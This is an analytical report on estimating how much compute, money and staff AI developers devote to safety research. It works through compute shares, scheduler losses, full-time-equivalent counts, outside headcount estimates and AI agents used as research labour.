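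Other news reports don't clearly distinguish the denominators. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that safety monitoring uses 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources, "depending on the task", much as Ghaffary did for Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives a third version, in which the 12 percent is the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research and so isn't a safety figure.

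Mint's version is the most likely to be right. Soni and Business Today also describe the 12 percent as safety's share of AI-driven research, and all three reported the figures soon after Anthropic released them. EconoTimes published its version more than a month later.

Anthropic called its figures conservative because, as Soni explains, it counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally. That rule is reasonable, but Dean and Larsen would use a stricter one, counting compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it mainly serves safety. Under their rule, Anthropic's safety share could well be lower than 6 percent. The figure is therefore conservative mainly in comparison with more generous counts of safety work.

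The bigger weakness is that the figure covers only one week. A large training run can raise the denominator one week and be over by the next. If a company uses 3,000 of its 60,000 research accelerators for safety (invented numbers), the share is 5 percent. When a big run ends and only 40,000 research accelerators are busy, the share rises to 7.5 percent, although the safety team still uses 3,000. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if developers agree to slow down together. A year of weekly figures would show whether the July week was typical.

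OpenAI's comparable statement is even harder to convert into an amount. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, the company said that it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. This describes a change, so the total depends on how much compute safety work already had. It also matters whether the 5 to 10 percent is a share of the whole fleet or of research compute, and whether the chips went to researchers or to monitoring other workloads.

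If the share were of the whole fleet, the move would involve 87,000 to 174,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. That is several times the 20,000 in the example above. If the share were of research compute, and research took half of the fleet, the range would be 43,500 to 87,000. Any of these amounts would be large by the standards of 2023, but the range is so wide that the statement is better evidence of a change in direction than of a budget.

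### Estimating the denominator from outside

Developers seldom publish the size of their computing fleets, so outsiders estimate it from chips, electricity or money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its separate estimates of OpenAI's fleet and of the chips in operation worldwide are consistent with that range, implying about 11 or 15 percent, depending on how long chips take to install.

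Electricity provides a rough cross-check. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an example. At the same ratio, 12 gigawatts would power about 11 million H100-equivalents, and probably more, since newer chips tend to do more work per watt. 20,000 H100-equivalents from the 2023 pledge would then be less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's fleet.

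Spending figures can be more current. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. If the 5 to 10 percent that OpenAI mentioned is a share of this total, it comes to between $2.5 billion and $5 billion for a full year.

All three methods give the size of the whole fleet, or the cost of running it. For a figure like Anthropic's, which is a share of research compute, the estimator also needs to know how the company divides its compute. Epoch AI has tried to estimate this from press reports on Anthropic's finances. In December 2025, the company's optimistic projections for that year showed a loss of $5.2 billion (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) on revenue of $4.5 billion, which suggests total expenses of $9.7 billion. The same reporting put the cost of training its models at $4.1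 billion, or about 42 percent of expenses. That percentage is a share of all spending, including salaries, so it isn't research's share of compute.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering is a better source. Of the $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure spending for the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion was for purposes other than serving customers. Applying the 6 percent to that part gives a rough amount for safety:

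0.06 × $5.93 billion = $356 million

This is 4 percent of the $8.95 billion total. Applying "6 to 12 percent of computing resources" to the total would give $537 million to $1.07 billion, up to three times as much.

The $356 million is approximate, because the categories in the accounts may not match those in Anthropic's post. The $5.93 billion can include internal use unrelated to AI research, such as staff using Claude to write contracts. "Infrastructure" may cover costs not included in a count of chip use. If the safety teams run experiments on older and cheaper chips, their share of spending would be lower than their share of compute.

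The size of the non-serving part is also uncertain, but this matters less. Gan uses a higher minimum of 73 percent for the share of one frontier lab's compute spending that doesn't go to serving paying customers. Applied to Anthropic's $8.95 billion, that would be $6.53 billion, and 6 percent of it is $392 million, or 4.4 percent of the total. Part of the difference may be compute for people who use Claude for free, since they are customers but don't pay.

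A mismatch in dates has a much larger effect. The sampled week was in July, but the spending figures end in June, and Anthropic's spending was rising quickly. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of about $4.5 billion per quarter in the first two quarters.

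The $356 million comes to about $14 million a week. If third-quarter spending was spread evenly and 66 percent of it again went to purposes other than serving customers, 6 percent of that portion is about $30 million for the sampled week. Spending probably rose during the quarter, so the true figure for mid-July may lie between the two. Using third-quarter spending more than doubles the estimate, even though the percentage is the same.

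In You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At Anthropic's rate, a company could cut its safety share from 6 percent to 3 and still spend twice as much on safety as the year before. Whether this counts as progress depends on what the estimate is for. The absolute amount is the right measure for judging which experiments a team can run. The share is a better measure of how the company weighs safety against capability, and of whether safety research can keep up with the models it has to study.

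Proposed minimums need the same treatment as reported figures. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for developers to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent isn't directly comparable with that third, because a budget includes salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" could cover work that Anthropic doesn't count as safety. A third of the $5.93 billion would be nearly $2 billion for the half-year, more than five times the estimated $356 million. Plausible corrections to the categories seem too small to close that gap, though a developer with many safety staff and modest experiments would come closer to the minimum in money than in compute.

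Better disclosure would remove some of this guesswork, but probably not all. Dean and Larsen think a demanding audit could limit the error in a company's reported split to about 6 percent, even if the company were trying hard to mislead. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to low-capability research in their example. Such an audit could confirm a large shift away from capability research, but it would be less useful for telling whether a small safety budget had grown from 3 percent to 4.

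### The invented developer's compute

When asked, the invented developer explains that its 10 percent is a share of research compute, which makes up 60 percent of the fleet. Monitoring uses half of the safety compute, as before. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Invented developer | Calculation | Accelerators | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute as most readers would understand it | 100,000 × 0.10 | 10,000 | 10 percent |
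| Research compute | 100,000 × 0.60 | 60,000 | 60 percent |
| Safety compute, broad count | 60,000 × 0.10 | 6,000 | 6 percent |
| Safety compute without monitoring, narrow count | 6,000 × 0.50 | 3,000 | 3 percent |

Over four weeks, 3,000 accelerators running day and night provide about 2 million accelerator-hours. This is the capacity allocated to safety research and evaluation, before any derating.

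## How much allocated compute researchers can use

The invented developer's safety team is allocated about 2 million accelerator-hours over four weeks, but it won't be able to use them all. To run an experiment, a researcher submits a job to a scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which chips. The job waits in a queue until enough suitable chips are free. Once it starts, a more important job may take its chips or a fault may stop it, and the researcher then has to repeat some of the work.

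Some of these problems waste accelerator-hours, and others delay the work. A job uses no chips while it waits two days in a queue, but one that crashes after running for two days may have used many accelerator-hours without producing usable results.

### Queues, priority and pre-emption

A cluster is a group of accelerators linked so that they can work on one job. In a busy cluster, how long a job waits depends mostly on its priority. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a scheduler that puts all jobs in a single strict order, and this order determines which chips each job may use. If a high-ranking job needs chips that a lower-ranking one is using, the scheduler moves or stops the lower-ranking job. Engineers call this pre-emption.

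Low-priority jobs also tend to get worse machines. Each of Reflection AI's racks holds 18 servers, and the main job gets the 16 that perform best. The other two are spares, which low-priority jobs can use until the main job needs to replace a server.

A pre-empted job normally restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. In an invented example, a job saves a checkpoint every two hours, loses its chips twice a day and takes half an hour to restart. Each pre-emption wastes an hour of work on average, plus the half-hour restart, so the job loses three hours a day, or 12.5 percent of a full day's running, not counting any time back in the queue. *LOCAL* (2026) measured the same trade-off on a much smaller scale, with a single GPU that served a user and trained a model in the background. Pre-emption cut the background training by 21.6 percent, while the longest waits for the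 user's requests fell from about 4.1 seconds to 2.7. The percentages would be different in a large cluster, but there too the low-priority job makes less progress so that higher-priority work can start sooner.

The time an evicted job spends back in the queue can be worse than the work it lost. According to *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026), common schedulers such as Slurm give no formal guarantee of performance, and evicted jobs rejoin the queue, which makes waits harder to predict. The paper proves that waiting time has a finite limit for some queued jobs but not for others. A manager would presumably step in before a job had waited for months, but a test that has to finish before a release needs a firmer guarantee than that.

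Queues can also change an experiment. In *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a study of an alternative way to train neural networks, researchers chose their settings on one type of chip, but queue constraints then led them to move all 420 test models to another. They kept the 60-second training limit for each model, and the models completed about 35 percent more updates on average than in the earlier runs. The scheduler also interrupted five runs, which they had to repeat from scratch.

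### Chip type, memory and network limits

A team may receive its full number of accelerators, but of a type that doesn't suit its work or software. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. In an interview in sozai.app's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, says the company gives each chip generation the work it suits best. He says Anthropic needed years to become this flexible and writes its own compilers, the programs that translate code for a particular chip. A safety researcher whose tools work only on Nvidia chips can't immediately use a thousand spare Google ones.

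Many experiments need a minimum number of chips at once because the model has to fit in their memory. Reflection AI's Beam model has 501.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need at least 13 of them to load the model in that form, and more to run it. If only four chips are ever free at the same time, the researcher can't study Beam this way, however many accelerator-hours those chips provide in total.

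Adding chips doesn't always help either, because chips working on one job have to keep exchanging results. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) describes training jobs that speed up as teams add the first few servers and then level off, as congestion and the slowest machines hold up the rest. Network parts can also slow down without stopping, which *MCCL* (2026) calls a "gray failure". Such faults are harder to notice than a crash and can slow a job for thousands of training steps.

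### Utilisation and goodput

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), one of two standard measures of how efficiently a job runs, is the useful arithmetic the job performs as a share of what its chips could do at their rated peak. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for any one token, so each token takes about 140 billion operations. Reflection AI's chips have a rated peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. At an MFU of 21 percent, each chip processes about 3,400 tokens per second.

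Goodput is the share of scheduled time that is productive. Reflection AI counts time as productive only if the training steps remain part of the final model's history, so time spent on steps lost in a crash doesn't count.

| Beam training stage | Duration | Goodput | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, 6,144 GPUs | 21.9 days | 77.0 percent | 18 percent on average, 21 percent when running steadily |
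| Last fifth of that run's steps, after fixes | 3.4 days | 92.3 percent | not given separately |
| Later training on longer texts | 69 hours | 81.3 percent | 13.7 percent |
| Later training on very long texts | 24.8 hours | 86.1 percent | 7.7 percent |

Allocated compute can be multiplied directly by goodput, but usually not by MFU. No training run reaches the chips' rated peak, and researchers already plan their experiments around ordinary speeds, so a team with an MFU of 21 percent hasn't lost 79 percent of its chips. Compute should be deducted only if the team runs below the speed it planned for. If it planned for an MFU of 20 percent and gets 15, its allocation should be multiplied by 0.75.

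MFU also varies with the design of the model and the length of the texts, so a low figure is weak evidence of waste. Parekh, in *AI*, relays a report that xAI's Colossus 1 cluster ran at 11 percent while training Grok models, compared with over 40 percent at other developers. Reflection AI's 21 percent is also below that level, but Beam activates less than a twentieth of its parameters for each token, and such models are generally harder to run near a chip's peak.

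### Hardware failures

During Beam's main training run, the job had to recover from failures 103 times, or about once every five hours. Resuming training typically took just under ten minutes, and getting close to full speed took another 50. The job crashed again before reaching that speed 19 times. The slow period lowers average MFU but not goodput, since training is still progressing, so an estimator needs both.

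The run also lost 1.7 of its 21.9 days because Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes. Even a company's main training run can lose about 8 percent of its time to other work. Excluding those days, goodput would have been about 83 percent.

Failures become more frequent as jobs get larger, because one broken part can stop every chip working on the job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. *MCCL* cites an estimate that 100,000 network links alone would produce a failure about every 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average. Scaling up Beam's record in proportion gives a failure every 17 minutes.

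At Beam's failure rate, a job on 64 chips would fail about once every 19 days. A safety team that mostly runs small jobs should therefore lose less compute to broken hardware than the company's largest training runs do.

Many jobs fail for reasons other than broken chips. According to *GPUAlert* (2026), roughly two in five jobs on a production-scale cluster fail before they finish. The share of accelerator-hours wasted can be lower, since a job that crashes in its first minute wastes almost nothing. The time lost depends partly on how quickly someone notices the failure. Reflection AI had engineers on call throughout its run, whereas a safety researcher whose job crashes at midnight may not find out until morning.

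| Loss | Who bears most of it |
|---|---|
| Power cuts, broken chips and network faults | Everyone, but large jobs most |
| Gap between rated peak and actual speed | Everyone, depending on the type of job |
| Crashes that nobody notices for hours | Teams without engineers on call |
| Waiting in the queue | Low-priority teams |
| Pre-emption | Low-priority teams |
| Older or slower machines | Mostly low-priority teams |
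| No access to the model under study | Teams without permission to use it |

A company-wide average therefore overstates how much compute a low-priority team can use. Outsiders rarely know what priority safety jobs get, but OpenAI refused most of its Superalignment team's requests for extra chips, which suggests that this team ranked low.

### Shared and reserved capacity

A team keeps its reserved chips even when it has nothing to run on them. In a shared pool, a team has only a claim on some of the chips, and its priority determines how many it can use. Anthropic's compute is a shared pool, and its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than the company had. Other users therefore always have a use for the safety team's chips.

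Rao says that Anthropic's teams each explain what they would do with more compute and then discuss the likely return on investment. The company also reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. If safety research counts as model development, it may benefit from that minimum, but it still has to compete with other research for a share of it. Safety teams are at a disadvantage when discussing returns, because preventing a disaster brings in no revenue.

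Customer demand also affects when research can run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. Newer software makes it much quicker to switch chips between uses. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends chips to other jobs when they aren't serving customers and can take them back within seconds.

Sharing has advantages for a safety team. Reserved chips often sit idle, and industry reports cited in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control* put average use of companies' GPU clusters at 5 to 30 percent. A pool can also handle uneven demand. A team with 3,000 reserved accelerators can't run an experiment that needs 9,000, but it could use 9,000 from a pool for one week in every three.

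Teams tend to need chips at the same time. Just before a release, engineers are finishing the model and preparing to serve it to customers, while the safety team has the most testing to do. The best arrangement is probably a shared pool with a guaranteed minimum for safety that no other job can pre-empt. Schedulers can already do something close to this. *GFS* (2025) presents one that forecasts each team's demand and gives low-priority jobs a quota of chips for a guaranteed time. It increased the share of GPUs occupied by jobs in production clusters by up to 22.8 percent, so a guarantee needn't leave chips idle.

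### Restricted clusters

Some safety research requires the model's weights or a view of its internal activity, and a researcher without that access can't do the work, however many chips they have. This problem may become more common. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. The restrictions are mainly meant to stop hackers from stealing the weights and the company's methods.

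Restricted clusters make theft harder, but they also divide the compute researchers can use. In a hypothetical example, a safety team has 3,000 accelerators but can use only the 300 inside the restricted cluster for experiments on the newest model. It can still use the other 2,700 for work on older or smaller models, so the estimator should report the two amounts separately.

Access rules can also favour safety research. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into stronger models. Safety, alignment and security researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal use. During the wait, safety researchers would face less competition for any chips that run the new model.

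Outside evaluators face the same barriers. Anthropic says it is giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that developers are falling short of that promise because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### Records an insider should request

Someone inside the company, such as a board member or an embedded evaluator, can replace most of this guesswork with the scheduler's own records. The most useful ones are weekly totals for each team, in accelerator-hours:

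- **Requested:** what the team's jobs would have needed, counting a resubmitted job only once.
- **Granted:** the time for which its jobs held chips, minus any work lost to pre-emption.
- **Pre-empted:** the work lost when other jobs took the chips.
- **Completed:** the time that contributed to a finished experiment or to progress the team kept.

Dividing granted hours by allocated hours gives the derating factor for queues and pre-emption, and dividing completed hours by granted hours gives the factor for failures. The records should also include the type of chip, the priority level and whether the chips could run the newest model. These totals reveal much less about a company's methods than its code does, so protecting intellectual property is a poor reason to withhold them.

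The clearest sign that a team can't use its full allocation is that it requests the full amount every week and gets much less. Another is a grant rate that is high over the year but falls sharply in the weeks before each release. The insider can also compare the team's largest completed job with its allocation. If a team is allocated 3,000 accelerators but has never run a job on more than 100, it may be getting only the capacity other teams leave unused. It may also prefer small experiments, so it is worth asking the researchers.

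Low compute requests are harder to interpret. The team may have too few people to use its chips, in which case staff are the binding constraint and more compute won't help. But researchers also stop asking after enough refusals, and the records would then show a high grant rate even though the team still needs more compute.

### The invented developer's usable compute

The developer in this example and all the figures in the table are invented. The developer's records show that its safety team gets 80 percent of its allocated compute hours and loses 10 percent of those to failures.

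| Invented developer | Calculation | Accelerators | Accelerator-hours in four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated to research and evaluation | from the narrow count | 3,000 | 2,016,000 |
| Granted | 3,000 × 0.80 | 2,400 | 1,612,800 |
| Completed | 2,400 × 0.90 | 2,160 | 1,451,520 |

The result is about 2 percent of the fleet. The 90 percent figure is close to what Reflection AI achieved after its fixes. At the company's 83 percent for the whole run, the team would have about 2,000 accelerators. Using the 77 percent figure would count some losses twice. It includes days when the cluster was doing other work, and the 80 percent figure already covers chips that go to other jobs.

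## Counting safety staff

The invented developer has 180 research and evaluation staff who use its 2,160 accelerators. The headcount doesn't show how much of their time goes to safety, so an estimator has to convert it into full-time equivalents (FTEs) before working out how much work they can do.

### From headcount to FTEs

The standard method comes from government statistics on research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) defines FTEs as the hours that a person or group actually spends on research in a given period, usually a year, divided by the normal working hours for that period. For one member of a safety team, the calculation is:

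FTE = share of a full-time contract × share of the period employed × share of working time spent on safety

In one of the manual's examples, an employee on a 40 percent contract works for half the year and spends 60 percent of that time on research. This person counts as 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12 FTE.

For a whole company, the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the period and the definition of safety work.
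2. List everyone who did any of that work, keeping employees separate from contractors and visiting fellows.
3. Calculate each person's FTE, with a maximum of 1. Someone who spends 50 hours a week on safety in a 40-hour job still counts as 1.
4. Check anyone below 0.1 FTE, which is about 20 working days a year. The manual advises including such people only if their contribution is significant.
5. Add up the FTEs and report the headcount next to the total.

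The table applies these steps to an invented team.

| Invented team | People | FTE each | Total FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work only on safety | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Engineers who spend 30 percent of their time on safety | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Full-time safety researcher who joined on 1 July | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety researcher on a 40 percent contract | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lawyers who give advice a few days a year | 2 | 0.02 | excluded |
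| Total | 9, or 11 with the lawyers | | 5.8 |

The company could truthfully announce that 11 people contribute to its safety work, although they provide the time of fewer than six.

Support staff count only if they serve the research directly. Under the manual's rules, an accountant who works for one research team counts as research staff, but the staff of a central accounting office that serves many teams do not. By the same logic, an engineer who maintains the safety team's own software counts as safety staff, but the engineers who keep the company's whole cluster running do not.

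The date of a headcount also matters in a growing company. If a safety department grows steadily from 100 to 200 people over a year, the company can report 200 in December, but it had only about 150 person-years of work that year. The OECD prefers a headcount on a fixed date, because a list of everyone who worked at the company during the year can easily include the same person twice.

### Sources for staff numbers

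Outsiders and insiders use different records, and each kind tends to produce its own error.

| Source | Available to | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles | Outsiders | Miss people with general job titles and count part-time work as full-time |
| Job advertisements | Outsiders | Show vacancies instead of current staff |
| Author lists | Outsiders | Miss people who don't publish and include temporary fellows |
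| Company statements | Outsiders | Use whatever definition suits the company |
| Time surveys | Insiders | Depend on memory, and staff may round up work that managers value |
| Project codes | Insiders | Record hours under whichever project has a budget |

Author lists show who took part in a project but not for how long. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, has five authors, who carried out the project partly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The paper reports that two of them spent seven days on one stage of the work. Counting all five as safety staff for a year could overstate the project's labour many times over.

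Outside counts can also overstate staff numbers by treating a whole organisation as relevant. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre on AI and society, at 25 FTEs. A reader who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of this was relevant to governing very powerful AI, which would be about six FTEs.

Job advertisements are better evidence of a company's plans than of its current staff. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open roles at the leading developers in early March 2026. Research accounted for 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work accounted for 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier.

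These research figures include capability work and may leave out safety jobs in engineering or policy, so they don't measure the share of openings in safety. They do indicate the scale of hiring. OpenAI's 21 chip development openings made up 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total and roughly 50 in research. But Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single listing might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings might already be large or might not exist yet.

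The wording of a job advertisement can help an estimator classify the job. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes Anthropic advertisements that name specific harms and offer pay in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. Anthropic said it needs such exact titles to find the right candidates, and that it regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test models before release and strengthen its defences. The stress-testing belongs in the narrow count of research and evaluation, while some of the defensive work belongs only in the broad count.

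Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements and a database of staff, revenue and compute at many developers. With the archive, an estimator can check whether safety openings stay listed for months, which may mean the company is struggling to fill them. The database is more useful for the denominator, the total number of employees.

Insiders should normally begin with a time survey. The OECD treats these surveys as useful when better data are missing, and statisticians often rely on them for universities, where staff split their time between teaching and research. Asking about last week will probably produce better answers than asking about last year. Payroll records provide a simple check, since a team's FTEs can't exceed its headcount.

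### The Glass.ai count

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) gives an outside estimate of the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to provide figures, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work.

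According to a column reprinted in Mint, Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or at most 3.4 percent. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three companies had 254 combined.

The figure of 373 is a headcount, and converting it to FTEs would lower it, although the column describes these people as working full time on safety. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely and included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Those participants may spend only a few hours on a company's products, and they usually aren't its employees, so they shouldn't be counted in a share of its workforce.

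The count also defined safety generously, covering people who align AI tools with human values, keep them secure or stop them from harming users' mental health. That is closer to the broad count than to the narrow one, so 373 is not the number of safety researchers.

Glass.ai could easily have missed safety staff. It looked at people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", but it could identify their work only from public descriptions. Olson acknowledged that the analysis probably overlooked some relevant staff at each company.

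OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to give their own. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind mentioned an extensive team across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". It added that the estimate of 119 "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks". xAI didn't reply.

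The companies are probably right that the headcount is too low, since Glass.ai could find only people whose work was visible online, but it is less clear that the count is too low in FTEs. If Glass.ai missed half of the relevant people, the true headcount would be 746. If those people spent three quarters of their time on safety, that would be about 560 FTEs, or 5 percent of 11,000. Reaching 10 percent would take about 1,100 FTEs, nearly three times the number of people Glass.ai found, so the conclusion that safety staff are a small minority would hold even if the count were quite far off.

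For Anthropic alone, even the share is uncertain. The count of 119 that Olson published in March is 2.2 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, but the company probably had fewer employees in March.

### Testing the claim that safety work is embedded

Anthropic's reply makes two claims that need different evidence. Anthropic could support the claim about people's day jobs by listing the number of people in each role, which would reveal very little about its methods. To show that other teams also do a significant amount of safety work, it would need data on how those teams spend their time.

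The claim about other teams is plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change at the company, which now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Engineers whose profiles mention only training may do some of the work of producing that evidence, and a count based on job titles would miss that work.

Several kinds of internal evidence would help confirm that safety work is embedded:

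- Engineers outside the safety teams have written safety goals, and their managers assess them on those goals.
- Project records show these engineers building safeguards or running safety tests in ordinary weeks as well as after an incident.
- The hours hold up when a product deadline approaches.
- Team leaders can say how many fewer people they would need if the safety tasks disappeared.

If only the company's mission statement mentions safety, or every team just completes an annual training course, the claim adds nothing to the count.

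The OECD describes much the same problem in research statistics. Counting only people whose main job is research underestimates the effort, while counting everyone who does any research overestimates it. The OECD therefore asks for both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTEs).

A sample survey can measure embedded safety work without questioning every employee. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 100 of them in dedicated safety teams. It surveys 200 of the other 1,900, chosen at random, and 20 report spending at least a tenth of their time on safety. On average, those 20 report spending a fifth of their time on it.

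If the sample is typical, 190 people outside the safety teams do embedded safety work, providing 190 × 0.2 = 38 FTEs. With sampling error, the range is about 22 to 54 FTEs. The company could say that 290 people work on safety, nearly three times the size of its safety teams, though the embedded staff add the equivalent of only 38 full-time workers.

As with training compute, only the extra time spent on safety should count. If an engineer spends ten hours building a feature and two more making it harder to abuse, two hours count as safety work.

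Very small contributions are harder to count. If the remaining 1,710 people in the example each spent 2 percent of their time on safety, they would add 34 FTEs, almost as many as the 38. The manual's threshold of 0.1 FTE would normally exclude them. That seems right for an estimate of research capacity, because such small amounts of time from so many people can't be combined to run an experiment. A company that wants credit for this time could report it separately.

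### AI agents as research labour

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps with limited supervision, now do some of the work in a safety team. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays per eight-hour human day equal 24.8 agent-hours, spread over agents that can run at the same time. That is little more than one agent per researcher running around the clock. The measure includes the running time of subagents, which other agents start to handle parts of a task, but doesn't account for the quality of the work.

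The figure measures working time, but it is easy to misread as output. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, describes it as 3.1 days of machine work for every day that researchers put in. OpenAI calls it "effort", both in the original post and in *The work now within reach*, its essay on the business case for AI. An agent that spends six hours repeating the same mistake has still put in six hours of "effort". The figure can also understate output, since a fast agent may finish in one hour what takes a person a day.

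Applying the ratio to safety staff would be equally wrong, because it covers OpenAI's whole research organisation. OpenAI calls anyone there a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its safety researchers may use agents more or less than their colleagues.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a direct test of agents on safety research. The research problem was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model performs no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

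Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each copy had its own workspace and a different suggested starting point, and they shared findings and code through a forum. They recovered 97 percent of the gap after a combined 800 hours, and the model use and training cost about $18,000.

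The result is impressive, but the agents had more resources than the researchers. Measured in eight-hour days, the agents had 100 days of running time, while the researchers had 14 days. The agents could also build on the researchers' methods and submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring. The comparison also leaves out the extensive work Wen and colleagues did to make the tests hard to cheat on.

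The agents' best method also worked on mathematics tasks, recovering 94 percent of the gap, but it recovered only 47 percent on coding. Another method made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 78 percent in the original test.

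Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single numerical score, and warns that most alignment problems aren't so neat. The experiment is good evidence that agents can speed up research that has a clear measure of success, but it gives no sound way to convert agents into FTEs. The running time comes to 0.4 of a 2,000-hour working year, but that figure ignores the quality of the results. Dividing 97 by 23 doesn't work either, because nobody knows how much longer the two researchers would have needed to reach 97 percent.

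### Entering agent work once

If a safety team runs agents on its own accelerator allocation, the estimate of its compute already includes the compute they use, and adding the agents to the staff total would count the same resource twice.

The mistake could be large. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, or over half the pay in the Anthropic advertisements described by Axios. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

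The estimator should usually count agent work as compute, because a company can measure accelerator-hours far more reliably than the number of people an agent replaces. If the agents run on accelerators outside the safety team's allocation, the estimator should add those to the team's compute. The estimator should count agents as labour only if the company has measured how much human work they save on similar tasks and how much time people spend directing and checking them. The estimator must then subtract the agents' accelerators from the compute total.

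FTEs should still count only people. Agents may make each person more productive, but the estimator can discuss that separately.

### Human review as a limit

More agents produce more results for people to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest:

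overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original work that becomes faster, and s is how many times faster it becomes. If agents do 80 percent of a research project ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08)). Even infinitely fast agents couldn't make it more than five times faster.

In a poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, reported by The Next Web, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's latest model as without AI. This is more optimistic than a strict limit on review might suggest, but it rests on people's impressions of their own work, so it is weak evidence for counting 100 safety researchers as 400.

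Agents still need a good deal of human attention on longer tasks. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents did.

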